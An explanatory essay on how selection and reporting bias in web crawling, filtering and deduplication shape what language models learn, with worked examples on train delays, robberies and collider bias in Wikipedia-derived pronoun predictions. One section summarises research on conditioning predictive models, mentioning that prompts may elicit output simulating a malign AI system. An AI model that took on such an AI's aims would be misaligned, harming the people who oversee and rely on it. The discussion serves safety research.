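# Selection effects and reporting bias in the text that language models learn from

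## How events become training text

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word), given the text so far. Developers train it by running it over a very large collection of writing, called the corpus, passage by passage. At each point, the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the token the writer used would get a slightly higher probability next time. Training continues this way over trillions of tokens.

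A corpus contains what people wrote, which is a partial record of what happened. Some people write a great deal and others nothing, some events get extensive newspaper coverage while others go unreported, and the teams that build corpora discard most of the available text. Anyone who asks a language model about the world therefore has to consider how its training text was produced and selected.

The predictor gives p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), the probability of token x_t given all the tokens before it, and training lowers the average of −log p over the corpus. The value of −log p is 0.69 for a token that had a probability of one half and 4.6 for one that had a probability of one in a hundred. The average is lowest when the probabilities match the proportions in which continuations occur in the corpus, regardless of how often things happen outside it.

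The probability of a continuation given the text before it is a conditional probability. The text a user supplies is called a prompt. Given the prompt "My train this morning was", a predictor might assign 30 per cent to "late", 15 per cent to "packed" and 1 per cent to "on time" (illustrative figures). Adding "For once," to the start should raise the probability of "on time". Both sets of probabilities describe what comes next when somebody writes those words, not how trains run.

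A base model is a predictor that has learned only from the corpus. Given the prompt about the train, it continues in the passenger's voice, probably with a complaint. A post-trained model is a base model that developers have trained further on instructions, human ratings or rewards. It would more likely answer the passenger, perhaps by asking how long the delay was. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the base model as learning to simulate many characters, and post-training as eliciting and refining one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the post-trained model still produces its reply by simulating how the Assistant would respond. If so, the corpus still matters after post-training, because the character comes from it.

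The two kinds of model have become somewhat less distinct. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models whose training text is all public. Late in the base model's training, the developers added 100 billion tokens that include instructions and worked reasoning, much of it machine-written, to prepare the model for post-training. So even a "base" model may have been trained on more than found text.

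### The stages of selection

Suppose the 8:15 train reaches the city on time on Monday and derails on Tuesday. Either event can influence a language model only if some account of it gets through a series of decisions that different people make for different reasons.

An event usually enters written text only if someone notices it and thinks it worth writing down. Passengers notice a late train, but when a train is on time they look at their phones, and only the signalling system records the arrival. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity: speakers give as much information as the occasion needs and leave out what the listener can already assume. They rarely mention, for example, that a man has two legs. People do report what they value even when it is unsurprising, such as the homes lost in a forest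 fire, and they leave out trivia even when it is rare, such as a scratch on the left arm. Genre also matters, since a sports page and a business paper over-report different things. An on-time arrival is both expected and trivial, and in the web text that Gordon and Van Durme counted, phrases about being late outnumbered phrases about being on time by roughly fifteen to one.

To write about an event, a person has to care about it and have the time, the literacy and a language that others read. A passenger on Monday may write "on the train, see you at nine", but she sends it to one colleague and it stays in a private chat. After the derailment on Tuesday, an editor decides to run the story and a platform's moderators decide to leave the passengers' posts up. Whether these texts last depends on whoever runs the archive or pays for the server. The investigators' report may sit in a public archive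 for decades, while the local paper's coverage can vanish when the paper folds. Owners also choose whether to put a text online and on what terms. They can put it behind a paywall or use a robots.txt file to ask automated visitors to keep out.

Next, programs called crawlers follow links and copy pages. Many developers start from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation. On its blog, Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation report which found that 64 per cent of 47 language models had used a filtered version of the archive. Replying to Allison (2024) in *URL seeds?*, Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel described the crawl as a stratified sample in which each registered domain is a stratum and the domain's rank by "harmonic centrality" sets the size of its sample. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* define this measure as H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u), summed over every other node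 u in the web's link graph, where d is the distance between the two nodes. A national newspaper, which is a few links away from nearly everything, therefore scores much higher than a commuters' forum to which hardly anyone links, and the crawler takes few of the forum's pages.

Nagel told Hugo (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, that the addresses come from links on public pages and from sitemaps, which are site owners' published lists of their own pages. A participant in another thread, *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, said that he follows some of the sitemap links, and only for "important" domains. The participant also wished for independent measurements of such choices.

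The largest AI companies publish little about what they do with the pages afterwards. Ettinger and colleagues publish all of it, and the web part of their corpus shrank like this:

| Point in the process | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Pages from 104 Common Crawl releases | 252.6 billion |
| After rules on spam, adult content, length, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
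| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mixture | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty reaches the model. The share of distinct content lost is smaller than the share of documents lost, because the crawler captured many pages repeatedly.

Engineers write filter rules to improve text quality, but the rules have side effects. The language rule keeps only English. In the separate pool of academic PDFs, Ettinger and colleagues drop any document that is more than 30 per cent tables or more than 20 per cent numbers. A similar rule would probably exclude an operator's punctuality statistics, one of the few public records of Monday's train. Another step removes personal documents that nobody meant to publish, such as bank statements. There is good reason to remove them, but doing so also removes some of the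 record of ordinary life. A quality filter then scores the remaining web pages by their resemblance to reference examples, mostly instructions, chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations. Audits of quality filters therefore examine whose pages score badly.

Deduplication mostly affects coverage of Tuesday's derailment. It keeps only one copy of an agency report that two hundred sites reprinted, but if twenty reporters wrote their own accounts, it keeps all twenty. This step can remove most of a dataset. For the English web data used to train the models in *Gaperon* (2025), removing near-copies across 99 crawl snapshots cut the dataset by 80 per cent.

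After deduplication, Ettinger and colleagues reintroduce repetition. They sort their web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, include the best-scoring pages up to seven times, and discard the worst. To set the share of each topic, they train many very small models on different mixtures, test them on benchmark tasks, and choose the mixture with the best predicted scores. That mixture has a far larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does. Benchmarks that emphasized question answering or coding led to different mixtures. The people who chose the benchmarks therefore determined how much a derailment story counts, without considering the subject at all. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026), from a different developer, describes the same sequence of filters, deduplication, source weights and extra copies of high-value text.

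### Three questions about the record

The reporting rate is the chance that an event of a given kind ends up in the corpus. It is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the event passed the earlier ones, so a zero at any stage keeps that kind of event out. Gordon and Van Durme called the resulting gap between reality and its description in text reporting bias. It is a form of selection bias, the distortion that arises when inclusion in the data depends on the thing being studied. The commuter, for example, wants to know about lateness, which is also what prompts people to write.

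Whether there is any distortion depends on the target population, meaning the people or situations the user wants the answer to be true of. If a commuter wants to know whether the 8:15 train is reliable, the target population is every run of that train, and a predictor trained mostly on complaints will mislead her. The same predictor works well for a novelist who wants a plausible complaint from a passenger on the platform, because her target population is complaints.

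It is easy to confuse three questions about a corpus: which things people write about, who does the writing, and what corpus builders keep. They need separate answers because each source of bias has a different remedy. A builder who kept every page on the web would still find few accounts of trains that ran on time, and a hundred new newspapers in neglected languages would probably also give more coverage to derailments.

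It is hard to identify the cause of a misrepresentation from a model's output alone. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) finds that four language models misrepresent the world's writing systems in the same ways. It concludes that the fault lies in a textual record shaped by centuries of "who could write about whom", on the grounds that four organisations had assembled their corpora independently. That history is surely part of the explanation. But if those organisations started from similar crawls and applied similar filters, as developers commonly do, that could also explain why their models agree. The finding shows that the misrepresentations have a common source, but not whether it lies in the historical record or in how the corpora were collected and filtered.

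### The camera comparison

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, use an analogy that covers all the stages. It comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an earlier report by Paul Christiano and others, in which a predictor forecasts what a security camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens that makes the footage look unchanged, the owner cannot learn of the theft from even a perfect forecast of the footage.

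Hubinger and colleagues use "camera" to mean any operation that maps the world to data. A language model's camera is its data collection procedure, which includes people putting text on the internet, the scraping and filtering of that text, and its division into tokens. A good predictor of such data would need some model of both the world and the camera. Hubinger and colleagues imagine the predictor as a network of hidden variables that represent aspects of the world. Given a prompt, it infers the states of the world most likely to have produced that text, then predicts the text that would follow.

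This is why they hold that a prompt conditions on an observation. The user would like to say "suppose there is a diamond in the vault" and can only say "suppose the camera shows a diamond in the vault". Write o for the prompt, w for a possible state of the world and y for the continuation. Then

P(y | o) = Σ_w P(y | w, o) · P(w | o), with P(w | o) proportional to P(o | w) · P(w).

P(o | w) is the probability that state w leads to text o and that the text gets through every stage of selection. To condition on a fact, we would like this probability to depend only on that fact, but it never quite does. For example, few people write "The 8:15 left on time" about an uneventful trip. The sentence turns up in accident reports and detective stories, so inferring the state from the text favors journeys on which something went wrong.

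Hubinger and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5, a post-trained OpenAI model, with the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The output began with a statement that no single solution exists, which is a fair guess at what a document under that heading would contain. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the heading, naming an alignment research group, the output became a document claiming a full solution. That output does not show whether the model had made its best attempt at solving the problem.

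This is a central difficulty for their own project. They hope to use strong predictors safely by carefully choosing the condition, so that the model depicts capable humans doing useful research rather than an AI system with aims of its own. The more impressive the text they ask for, the less likely it is that a human wrote it in the present, and the more likely it is to be a joke, fiction, or the work of a malign AI. They suggest ruling these out by adding many observations, such as news coverage of the result, signed testimonials from researchers, or metadata giving a document's web address and date. But each of these also reaches the model only as data, which somebody could have faked or mislabelled. And no prompt can give access to a matter if nothing about it could ever have entered the training data.

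In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose marking the difference between claims and facts in the training data. They would rewrite most sources as records of the form "someone claimed x", with author and date, and reserve plain factual statements for direct measurements, proofs and hypotheses. A user could then ask for the probability that x is true. They specify what this conversion must achieve but do not supply a finished method. It would help more with false claims than with unreported events, because an event nobody mentioned, such as a train arriving on time, leaves no record to convert.

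### Whether a model represents its own data collection

All this assumes that the model contains something like a representation of the world and of how events in it become training text, but a model need not contain either. Hubinger and colleagues list alternatives, including "a loose collection of heuristics" and a simulator that picks from a repertoire of humans. They reject the idea that a capable model simulates only one author at a time, because what an author writes depends on her surroundings. That is a reason to expect the model to represent some of the world, but a weaker reason to expect it to represent crawlers and filters.

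In one small test, researchers changed the dates on newspaper excerpts and asked an earlier GPT-3.5 model whether they were authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022, but it might reject one dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. Models have improved greatly since then, but *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, found that recent models still had trouble weighing sources by reliability. The paper also points out that models are often trained on documents one at a time and hold knowledge that is "not cleanly attributed".

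Models may have trouble telling where a text comes from partly because developers discard the evidence. Reducing pages to plain text removes their web addresses, and *MAPLE* (2026) reports a modest but consistent gain, on news text and at the scales it tested, from keeping such information during training. But in experiments on artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with source labels were worse at inferring a document's hidden type from a short prompt, and caught up only when the prompt was long. Whether a model can infer a text's source therefore seems to depend on how developers trained it and how much of the text it sees.

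The objection is a reason not to read every answer as an inference about the world from selected evidence, but selection can still do harm. Training pushes a model's probabilities toward the proportions in the corpus whether or not the model represents the editors and crawlers that selected the text. A model without such a representation will still expect the 8:15 to be late, and it will have no basis for adjusting that expectation when a user asks it to allow for the mornings nobody wrote about.

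## What a perfect predictor of selected text would learn

If a predictor is trained perfectly, its probabilities equal the proportions in its corpus. Any gap between those probabilities and real-world frequencies then comes from selection, and a short formula gives its size.

Let x stand for the circumstances, such as an evening in a certain city, and y for what happens. In the world, y happens with probability p(y | x). Write s(x, y) for the reporting rate of outcome y in circumstances x. Assume for now that every account in the corpus is accurate and that no event yields more than one. Then the share of accounts of x in which y happened is

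p_text(y | x) = p(y | x) · s(x, y) / Σ_y′ p(y′ | x) · s(x, y′).

The sum runs over every possible outcome y′ and makes the shares add up to one. It drops out when we compare two outcomes:

p_text(y₁ | x) / p_text(y₂ | x) = [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₂ | x)] × [s(x, y₁) / s(x, y₂)].

The odds in the text equal the odds in the world times the ratio of the reporting rates. If people wrote half as much about everything, the odds in the text would stay the same.

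Statisticians knew this relation long before language models. Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, traces it to a 1934 paper by Ronald Fisher on how researchers' methods of finding cases affect the frequencies they estimate. In one of Rao's examples, a researcher asks schoolchildren how many children their parents have. A family with six children has six times as many chances to enter the data as a family with one, so the average comes out too high even though every child answers truthfully.

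### Robberies and quiet evenings

In an imaginary city, a robbery happens on 1,000 of 1,000,000 evenings. Somebody writes up half of the robberies, but only one in 10,000 of the evenings without one.

| | Robbery | Quiet evening |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings in the world | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Reporting rate | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Accounts in the text | 500 | about 100 |

Robberies make up 0.1 per cent of the evenings and 83 per cent of the accounts. The formula gives the same result. The odds of a robbery are 1 to 999, and people are 5,000 times as likely to write about an evening with a robbery as one without, so the odds in the text are about 5 to 1. A perfect predictor of this text, given the opening words of an account of an evening, would put the probability of a robbery at about five in six.

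Anyone who knows the two reporting rates can undo the distortion by division. Dividing the 500 robbery accounts by 1/2 gives 1,000 robberies, and dividing the hundred or so quiet accounts by 1/10,000 gives 999,000 quiet evenings. If she instead believes that people write up one quiet evening in 5,000, she will infer only about 500,000 quiet evenings, and her estimate of the robbery rate will double to 0.2 per cent. The rate for quiet evenings is also harder to find out, because it requires a count of evenings that nobody described. Still, a poor correction here is better than none. If she took that rate to be 1 in 1,000, which is wrong by a factor of ten, she would estimate a robbery rate of 1 per cent, much nearer the true 0.1 per cent than the uncorrected 83 per cent.

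Some comparisons need no correction. Suppose the odds of a robbery are twice as high on Saturdays, and people write about Saturdays in the same way as other nights. The odds in the text might then be 10 to 1 for Saturdays and 5 to 1 for other nights, which is still a ratio of two. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, note that this odds ratio stays the same when selection depends on the outcome alone. Comparing percentages would be misleading, because robberies fill 91 per cent of Saturday accounts and 83 per cent of the others, which makes Saturday look only slightly worse when the real risk is double.

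### When selected text is enough

Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that selected data alone can give the right conditional if and only if, once x is known, the outcome does not affect whether a case is selected. For example, reporters can write a hundred times as much about a city as about a village without biasing the conditional, provided that within each place they are equally likely to report every outcome. For each x, s(x, y) then has the same value for every y and cancels out of the formula.

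If the outcome does affect selection, a larger corpus cannot correct the resulting bias. The proof constructs two worlds with different true probabilities that produce identical data. In the evenings example, the second world could be a city with robberies on about 833,000 of its million evenings, whose residents write up 6 evenings in every 10,000 whether or not there was a robbery. That city also produces 500 accounts of robberies and 100 of quiet evenings. Someone with only these counts could not tell which city they came from, even with a thousand times as many accounts.

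A reporting rate of zero is worse still, because the true count can't be recovered by dividing the reported count by the rate. Rao gives the example of couples who both carry the gene for albinism without having the condition. Researchers discover such couples only when they have an albino child, so couples whose children are all unaffected look like any other family. Each child of two carriers has a one in four chance of albinism, so a couple with three children has none affected with probability (3/4)³, or 42 per cent. Researchers can use this probability to work out how many families they are missing, but few subjects have a law that makes such a calculation possible.

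Outside data can also help. Let c be some further feature, such as a person's age, that affects who writes. If the outcome makes no difference to selection once x and c are known, Bareinboim and colleagues show that

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c, recorded) · P(c | x).

The first factor comes from the selected data and the second from an unselected source such as a census. Reweighting uses the same idea, giving some documents or answers more weight so that the weighted data match a chosen population. It cannot help with an outcome that nobody of any age records.

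Sometimes part of the data on the missing cases survives. Rao describes skulls from ancient African graves, where researchers could measure the capacity of the intact skulls but only some of the length, breadth and height of the broken ones. In at least two series of skulls, the intact ones had a smaller average capacity than researchers estimated for the broken ones, which suggests that small skulls survive better. Averaging only the intact skulls would therefore underestimate the average capacity. Rao proposes using the intact skulls to learn how capacity depends on the other measurements, then using that relation to estimate the capacity of the broken ones. This works if broken and intact skulls of the same dimensions have the same capacity on average.

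That assumption belongs to a general theory of missing data. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains his types with a weighing scale that sometimes fails to give a reading, and each type corresponds to a pattern of reporting rates:

| Type of missing data | Why the scale fails | Reporting rate | Effect on the conditional |
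|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | The battery runs out | The same for every event | None, apart from fewer examples |
| Missing at random | It fails more on soft surfaces, and the surface is on record | Depends on x alone | None, though some circumstances have few examples |
| Missing not at random | It fails more with heavy objects | Depends on y | Distortion |

An analyst using the scale knows how many readings are missing because each failed weighing leaves a blank in the notebook, but a corpus contains no record of an evening that nobody described. Rao gives separate formulas for the two situations. For data missing not at random, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends finding out more about the causes, or repeating the analysis under several assumptions to see how much the answer changes. The change from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 above was a small example of the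 second approach.

### Thin coverage

Selection on x alone would not harm a perfect predictor, but a real one has to learn from a limited number of accounts. If the corpus has 100,000 accounts of evenings in the city and three from the village, the predictor may learn very little about the village even if the accounts represent both places fairly.

Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, measured how well models learn next-word probabilities in contexts that differ in frequency and in the number of plausible continuations. They generated artificial text from a table of three-word sequences found in simple stories, so they knew the true probability of every next word. They trained a small model on 100 million tokens of this text. Among contexts that appeared equally often, the model's error grew with the number of plausible continuations. The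 model's predictions were too spread out, consistently giving some probability to words that never occurred in the given context.

Part of the reason is that each plausible word appears less often. In a simplified model with k equally likely continuations, a vocabulary of d tokens and a long training time t, Zucchet and colleagues find that the error is about k(d − k)/(td). When k is small compared with d, this is close to k/t, so a context with ten possible continuations has about ten times the error of a context with one. By this reasoning, what happens on an ordinary evening, which has many possible answers, needs more coverage than a fixed fact such as the name of the village.

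Zucchet and colleagues also found the pattern when they compared two OLMo-2 models trained on natural text, using the 13-billion-parameter model as a stand-in for the truth and testing the 1-billion-parameter model against it. They acknowledge that the larger model is itself far from the true distribution, so this is weaker evidence than the artificial text. However, the small model did well in some rare contexts by copying from earlier in the passage, and structure shared with common contexts can make up for a lack of examples. A predictor may therefore do well on the village by using what it learned about the city. Whether this is good depends on how alike the two are, and three accounts are too few to check that.

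### What omissions reveal

The two cities with identical counts would be easy to tell apart in practice, because text contains much more than the bare records of x and y that the impossibility proof covers. In the safer city, a victim might write that nothing like this had ever happened on her street, and the police might publish an annual total. One sentence that puts the robbery rate at one evening in a thousand is more useful to a reader than all 600 accounts. A guidebook that recommends a walk after dinner implies that the walk is safe. These other statements also pass through selection, and some of them are false.

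Even raw frequencies give some information about what is plausible. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) points out that "using a fork" is both more plausible than "eating a fork" and more common in text. The thesis cites Keller and Lapata (2003), who found that for frequent word pairs, probabilities calculated from a large web corpus had a rank correlation of 0.6 with people's judgments of plausibility (1 would mean identical ordering).

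A reader who understands why writers omit things can do better than counting. *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions* (Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that learns from news reports this way. In one example, a football report mentions that Denver won and that Kansas City was the visiting team. It omits that Kansas City lost and that Denver was at home, because any reader can work that out. Another report calls a man "an Egyptian-born Canadian" because a reader who knew only his birthplace would guess the wrong citizenship.

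The program treats what happened and what the report mentions as separate variables. It pairs a candidate rule about the world ("if one team won, the other lost") with a rule about writing ("a report that names the winner leaves out the loser"). Each rule j has a weight w_j, and the probability of a full description of facts and mentions is proportional to exp(Σ w_j), summed over every instance of a rule that the description satisfies. Since the program sees only the mentions, it alternates between two steps. It estimates the unmentioned facts from the current weights, then adjusts the weights to fit those estimates. Sorower and colleagues compared it with a similar program that assumed writers omit facts at random:

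| Test on news reports | With a model of omissions | Assuming random omission |
|---|---|---|
| Football games completed, of those the correct rules could complete | 100% | 50% |
| Probability given to the right citizenship, when unmentioned | 1.000 | 0.969 |
| Probability given to the right birthplace, when unmentioned | 1.000 | 0.565 |
| Probability given to a hijacked ship's country of ownership, when unmentioned | 1.000 | 0.459 |
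| Probability given to a hijacked ship's flag, when unmentioned | 1.000 | 0.519 |

The football result is the most convincing. The test reports mentioned either the winner or the loser, but not both, in 98 per cent of games, where random omission would predict 48 per cent, and the rules of the sport determine who the unnamed loser was. In a separate test on artificial reports, every record the program learned from was incomplete. It still reconstructed 41 per cent of the games, although it also learned the rule that the home team always wins.

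The ship example shows how much an estimate can depend on reading omissions correctly. Of 41 stories about hijackings, 16 gave both the owner's country and the flag, and the two differed in 14 of those, or 88 per cent. If the other 25 stories gave one country because both were the same, only 34 per cent of all the ships sailed under a foreign flag. But the paper does not describe checking those 25 ships against a register, and a reporter may not have known the flag. The perfect scores for ships therefore seem to depend on assuming the maxim they are meant to support.

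Later work on language models ran into the same difficulty. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) proved that if authors never said what a reader could already infer, a perfect predictor's probabilities would reveal whether one sentence follows from another. But real authors repeat themselves. When *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) tried the resulting test, it worked better with its direction reversed. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that people restate important points and spell out conclusions after giving their reasons. An inference from what writers leave out therefore depends on correctly explaining why they leave it out, and a wrong explanation can reverse the conclusion.

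### Token probabilities and event probabilities

A user can get the chance of a robbery from a language model by reading off the probability it gives to the word "robbery" as a continuation, or by asking it to state a percentage. Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that only the second method is sound, unless someone trains a separate estimator for the purpose.

Wagner and Abend's main example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. If a model is continuing a story about a toss, the probability it gives "heads" should match how often people write "heads" in such stories, which is 60 per cent only if the stories report tosses faithfully. If someone asks the model to predict a toss that nobody has seen, it will be right most often if it always says "heads", so an ideal model would give that word a probability of 100 per cent. If someone asks how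 likely heads is, the right answer is "60 per cent". Wagner and Abend call this last method second-order prediction.

Wagner and Abend analyze the unseen toss by imagining a writer with beliefs and a strategy for answering. The probability of the word matches the probability of the event only if the writer's belief is correct and she chooses her answers at random in proportion to it, which nobody who wants to be accurate would do. Much of post-training rewards good individual answers, which pushes a model toward its single best guess. Researchers often call a post-trained model overconfident when the probability it puts on its answers is higher than the share that are right. Wagner and Abend think this is a category error, because the two numbers were never supposed to agree.

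The opposing view is that token probabilities, perhaps after a simple transformation, are good enough estimates of event probabilities. According to the selection formula, the transformation would have to divide each token probability by the event's reporting rate and then rescale. This would work for a base model that is continuing text if anyone knew the rates, so the objection to using its token probabilities is mainly practical. The objection is more serious for a model that has been told to predict, because its probabilities no longer follow the proportions in the text at all.

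Wagner and Abend concede that the percentages models give are often poorly calibrated, though they cite evidence that these are still better than token probabilities. They see no fundamental obstacle to improving them through further training, but that seems too hopeful when whether people write about an event depends on how it turned out. By their own analysis, a stated probability is right only if the belief behind it is right, and a belief formed from 500 stories about robberies and 100 about quiet evenings could be badly wrong. The advantage of asking for a percentage is that the model can draw on crime statistics, or on what it has learned about why people write, instead of reproducing the mix of stories.

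The user should ask for a number rather than a phrase, though. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models attach higher probabilities to hedging words than people do. If a model calls a side effect "unlikely" when it estimates a 20 per cent chance, a patient might take the word to mean 10 per cent and worry less than she should (these figures are again illustrative). Asking the models to explain their choices made their answers more consistent but did not close the gap between models and people.

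## Correlations created by what gets recorded

Selection can make robberies look common, and it can also create a correlation between two unrelated things. For example, a person's year of birth is almost useless for predicting whether they are a man or a woman, because every generation has about equal numbers of each, but it is quite a good predictor among people who have a Wikipedia page.

A causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, helps explain why. Birth year and gender have no arrow between them. Each has an arrow to a third variable, access to the resources and recognition that make somebody notable, because women had less access than men and the difference was larger in the past. Another arrow runs from access to having a Wikipedia page.

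Collider bias is a correlation that arises because two things both affect whether a case enters the record. For example, birth year and gender are independent in the population as a whole, but Wikipedia includes only people who had enough access to get a page. Few women born long ago did, so a woman with a page was probably born fairly recently. The name comes from causal diagrams, in which statisticians call a variable a collider if two arrows point to it.

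Suppose, with invented figures, that a million men and a million women were born in 1801, and the same numbers in 1981. One in 1,000 men born in each year gets a page, compared with 1 in 20,000 women born in 1801 and 1 in 2,000 women born in 1981.

| | Born in 1801 | Born in 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Men with a page | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Women with a page | 50 | 500 |
| Women's share of pages | 5% | 33% |

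Even if every page were accurate, a predictor trained on these pages would learn that an early birth year makes "he" more likely. That correlation exists in the pages but not in the whole population born in those years.

The odds in the world are 1 to 1 in both years, so by the selection formula the odds in the text equal the ratio of the reporting rates, which is 1 to 20 in the earlier year and 1 to 2 in the later one. The correlation appears because women's chances of being recorded rose relative to men's. Two causes of recording are not always enough to create a correlation. If men's chances had also risen tenfold, to 1 in 100, there would be 10,000 men and 500 women from 1981, and women's share would have stayed at 5 per cent.

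This kind of mistake is older than language models. Cyc is a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand so that a computer can reason with it. Gordon and Van Durme quote its founder, Douglas Lenat, who recalled in 1999 that the program once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous. Both birth year and fame had affected who got an entry. The reporting rate for obscure people from earlier times was zero, so the database contained no counterexamples.

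The selecting variable does not have to be caused by the other two. If you toss two coins many times and keep only the tosses in which exactly one came up heads, you can work out one coin's result from the other's. Yet the number of heads follows logically from the two results and is not caused by them. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) proposes the wider term "correlator bias" to cover such cases.

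### A test with missing pronouns

In *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, McMilin (2022) tested whether BERT and RoBERTa, two models from 2018 and 2019, had learned correlations of this kind. Both models fill in a blank using the words on either side of it, rather than continuing a text, and both were trained partly on Wikipedia.

McMilin gave the models sentences such as "In 1953, ____ was a teenager" and recorded the probabilities they assigned to male and female words in the blank. Combining two sentence patterns, five verb forms and six phrases for stages of life produced 60 sentences for each date or country. The stages ranged from "a child" to "all grown up". McMilin left out old age because many places have more elderly women than men. The dates ranged from 1801 to 2001, and the countries were the bottom ten and top ten in the World Economic Forum's Global Gender Gap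 ranking, from Afghanistan to Iceland.

Nothing in these sentences indicates gender, but the models gave female pronouns a higher probability for later dates and for countries with better rankings. *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022), an earlier paper that used 36 sentences per point and dates up to 2011, reports how closely the results followed a straight line. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect fit.

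| Model | Female, by date | Male, by date | Female, by country | Male, by country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 0.83 | −0.12 | 0.48 | −0.70 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.76 | −0.29 | 0.72 | −0.53 |
| BERT base, tuned on Wikipedia biographies | 0.93 | −0.93 | 0.76 | −0.76 |

McMilin tuned the third model on about 105,000 biographies to get a rough upper limit for the effect. Its only possible outputs were male and female, so its two columns mirror each other. These correlations measure how steady the trend is, not how large. For dates, the slope for female pronouns was about two fifths as steep in BERT large as in the tuned model, and about a quarter as steep in RoBERTa large.

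The weak figures for male pronouns by date may be consistent with the collider account, even though it implies that men's share should fall. McMilin observes that after 2000 both models became more likely to fill the blank with a gendered pronoun of either kind, which would raise the male figures. Women's share of the gendered predictions could then rise while the probability of "he" barely changed.

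Model size made no clear difference. The base and large versions of each model showed similar slopes, although the large ones are only about three times the size. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (McMilin, 2022) later extended the test to models that differ in size by a factor of more than 1,000, up to GPT-3, and again found little effect. Post-training seemed to matter more. The small effect of size is unsurprising if the correlation comes from the corpus, because a larger model fits the corpus more closely and should therefore keep the patterns it contains.

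### Why more of the same text does not help

You can quickly check Bareinboim and colleagues' condition for recovering a conditional distribution from selected data alone with a causal diagram. The condition fails if a path still connects the outcome to selection after conditioning on the input.

In McMilin's test, the input is the sentence and the outcome is the pronoun. Gender determines the pronoun and also affects access, which determines who gets into the corpus. A path therefore runs from the pronoun through gender and access to selection. Holding the sentence fixed doesn't block this path, because the sentence contains no information about gender. As with the two cities, we can't rule out from the pages alone that women really were 5 per cent of the people born in 1801.

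Outside data can fix this, but the fix is rather unsatisfying because nearly all the information would come from outside the corpus. A census would supply the proportion of men and women born in each year, and the corpus would supply only the pronoun that people use for a man or a woman. McMilin reaches a similar conclusion about reweighting what the model has learned. The only weight that would make gender independent of date again is zero, which means ignoring the model's answer.

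McMilin decided to use the correlation instead of removing it. If changing the date in a sentence changes the pronoun a model predicts, the rest of the sentence has probably not settled the matter. Take two sentences:

- "The doctor told the man that ____ would be on vacation next week."
- "The doctor told the man that ____ would be at risk without the vaccination."

Between early and late dates, RoBERTa large's probability for female pronouns shifted by 14 percentage points in the first sentence, where the blank refers to the doctor, and by 0.1 points in the second, where it refers to the man. Both sentences contain the word "man", so a nearby gendered word alone does not explain the difference.

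McMilin tried this on 480 sentences about 60 occupations and scored each model by averaging its success rates on sentences that settle the gender and sentences that leave it open, so that guessing would score 50 per cent. RoBERTa large scored 84 per cent and an instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 85. GPT-4 scored only 62, because its predictions changed with the date in just 24 per cent of the sentences that leave the gender open. McMilin suspects that the later models had seen this well-known set of sentences during training.

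A small simulation in the same paper shows why the correlation is strongest when a sentence leaves the question open. McMilin generated two independent random quantities and kept the roughly 5 per cent of cases in which their sum, plus some noise, was highest. Among those cases the two quantities were correlated, because a case with a low value of one needed a high value of the other to be kept. Selection barely changed the relation between the input and the outcome when the input contained a real cause of the outcome, but when it contained none, the selection effect was the only thing left to learn. A prompt that names the person is therefore less likely to be affected than one that asks for a story about "a doctor in 1850".

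### Other explanations for the slopes

The test shows that models link dates with gender, but it doesn't show that access to recognition is the reason. One alternative is confounding, in which a third factor causes both variables. It is hard to think of anything that influences both a person's birth year and their sex, so confounding is a poor explanation for the results on dates.

The results on countries are harder to interpret because country and gender are not quite independent in the world. Saudi Arabia, one of the ten lowest-ranked countries, has many more male than female residents because of its foreign workforce. Confounding and selection can also occur together, and Bareinboim and Tian point out in *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias* that methods designed to handle only one do not always work in that case.

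A more serious possibility is that text about the past really is about men. Sentences that mention 1916 are often about soldiers, and the models may have learned that. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) gives some idea of how strongly a period's writing ties gender to roles. One model tuned on books from the 1950s named a woman as the nurse in 74 per cent of its responses and as the chief executive in 8 per cent. These associations partly reflect who held those jobs.

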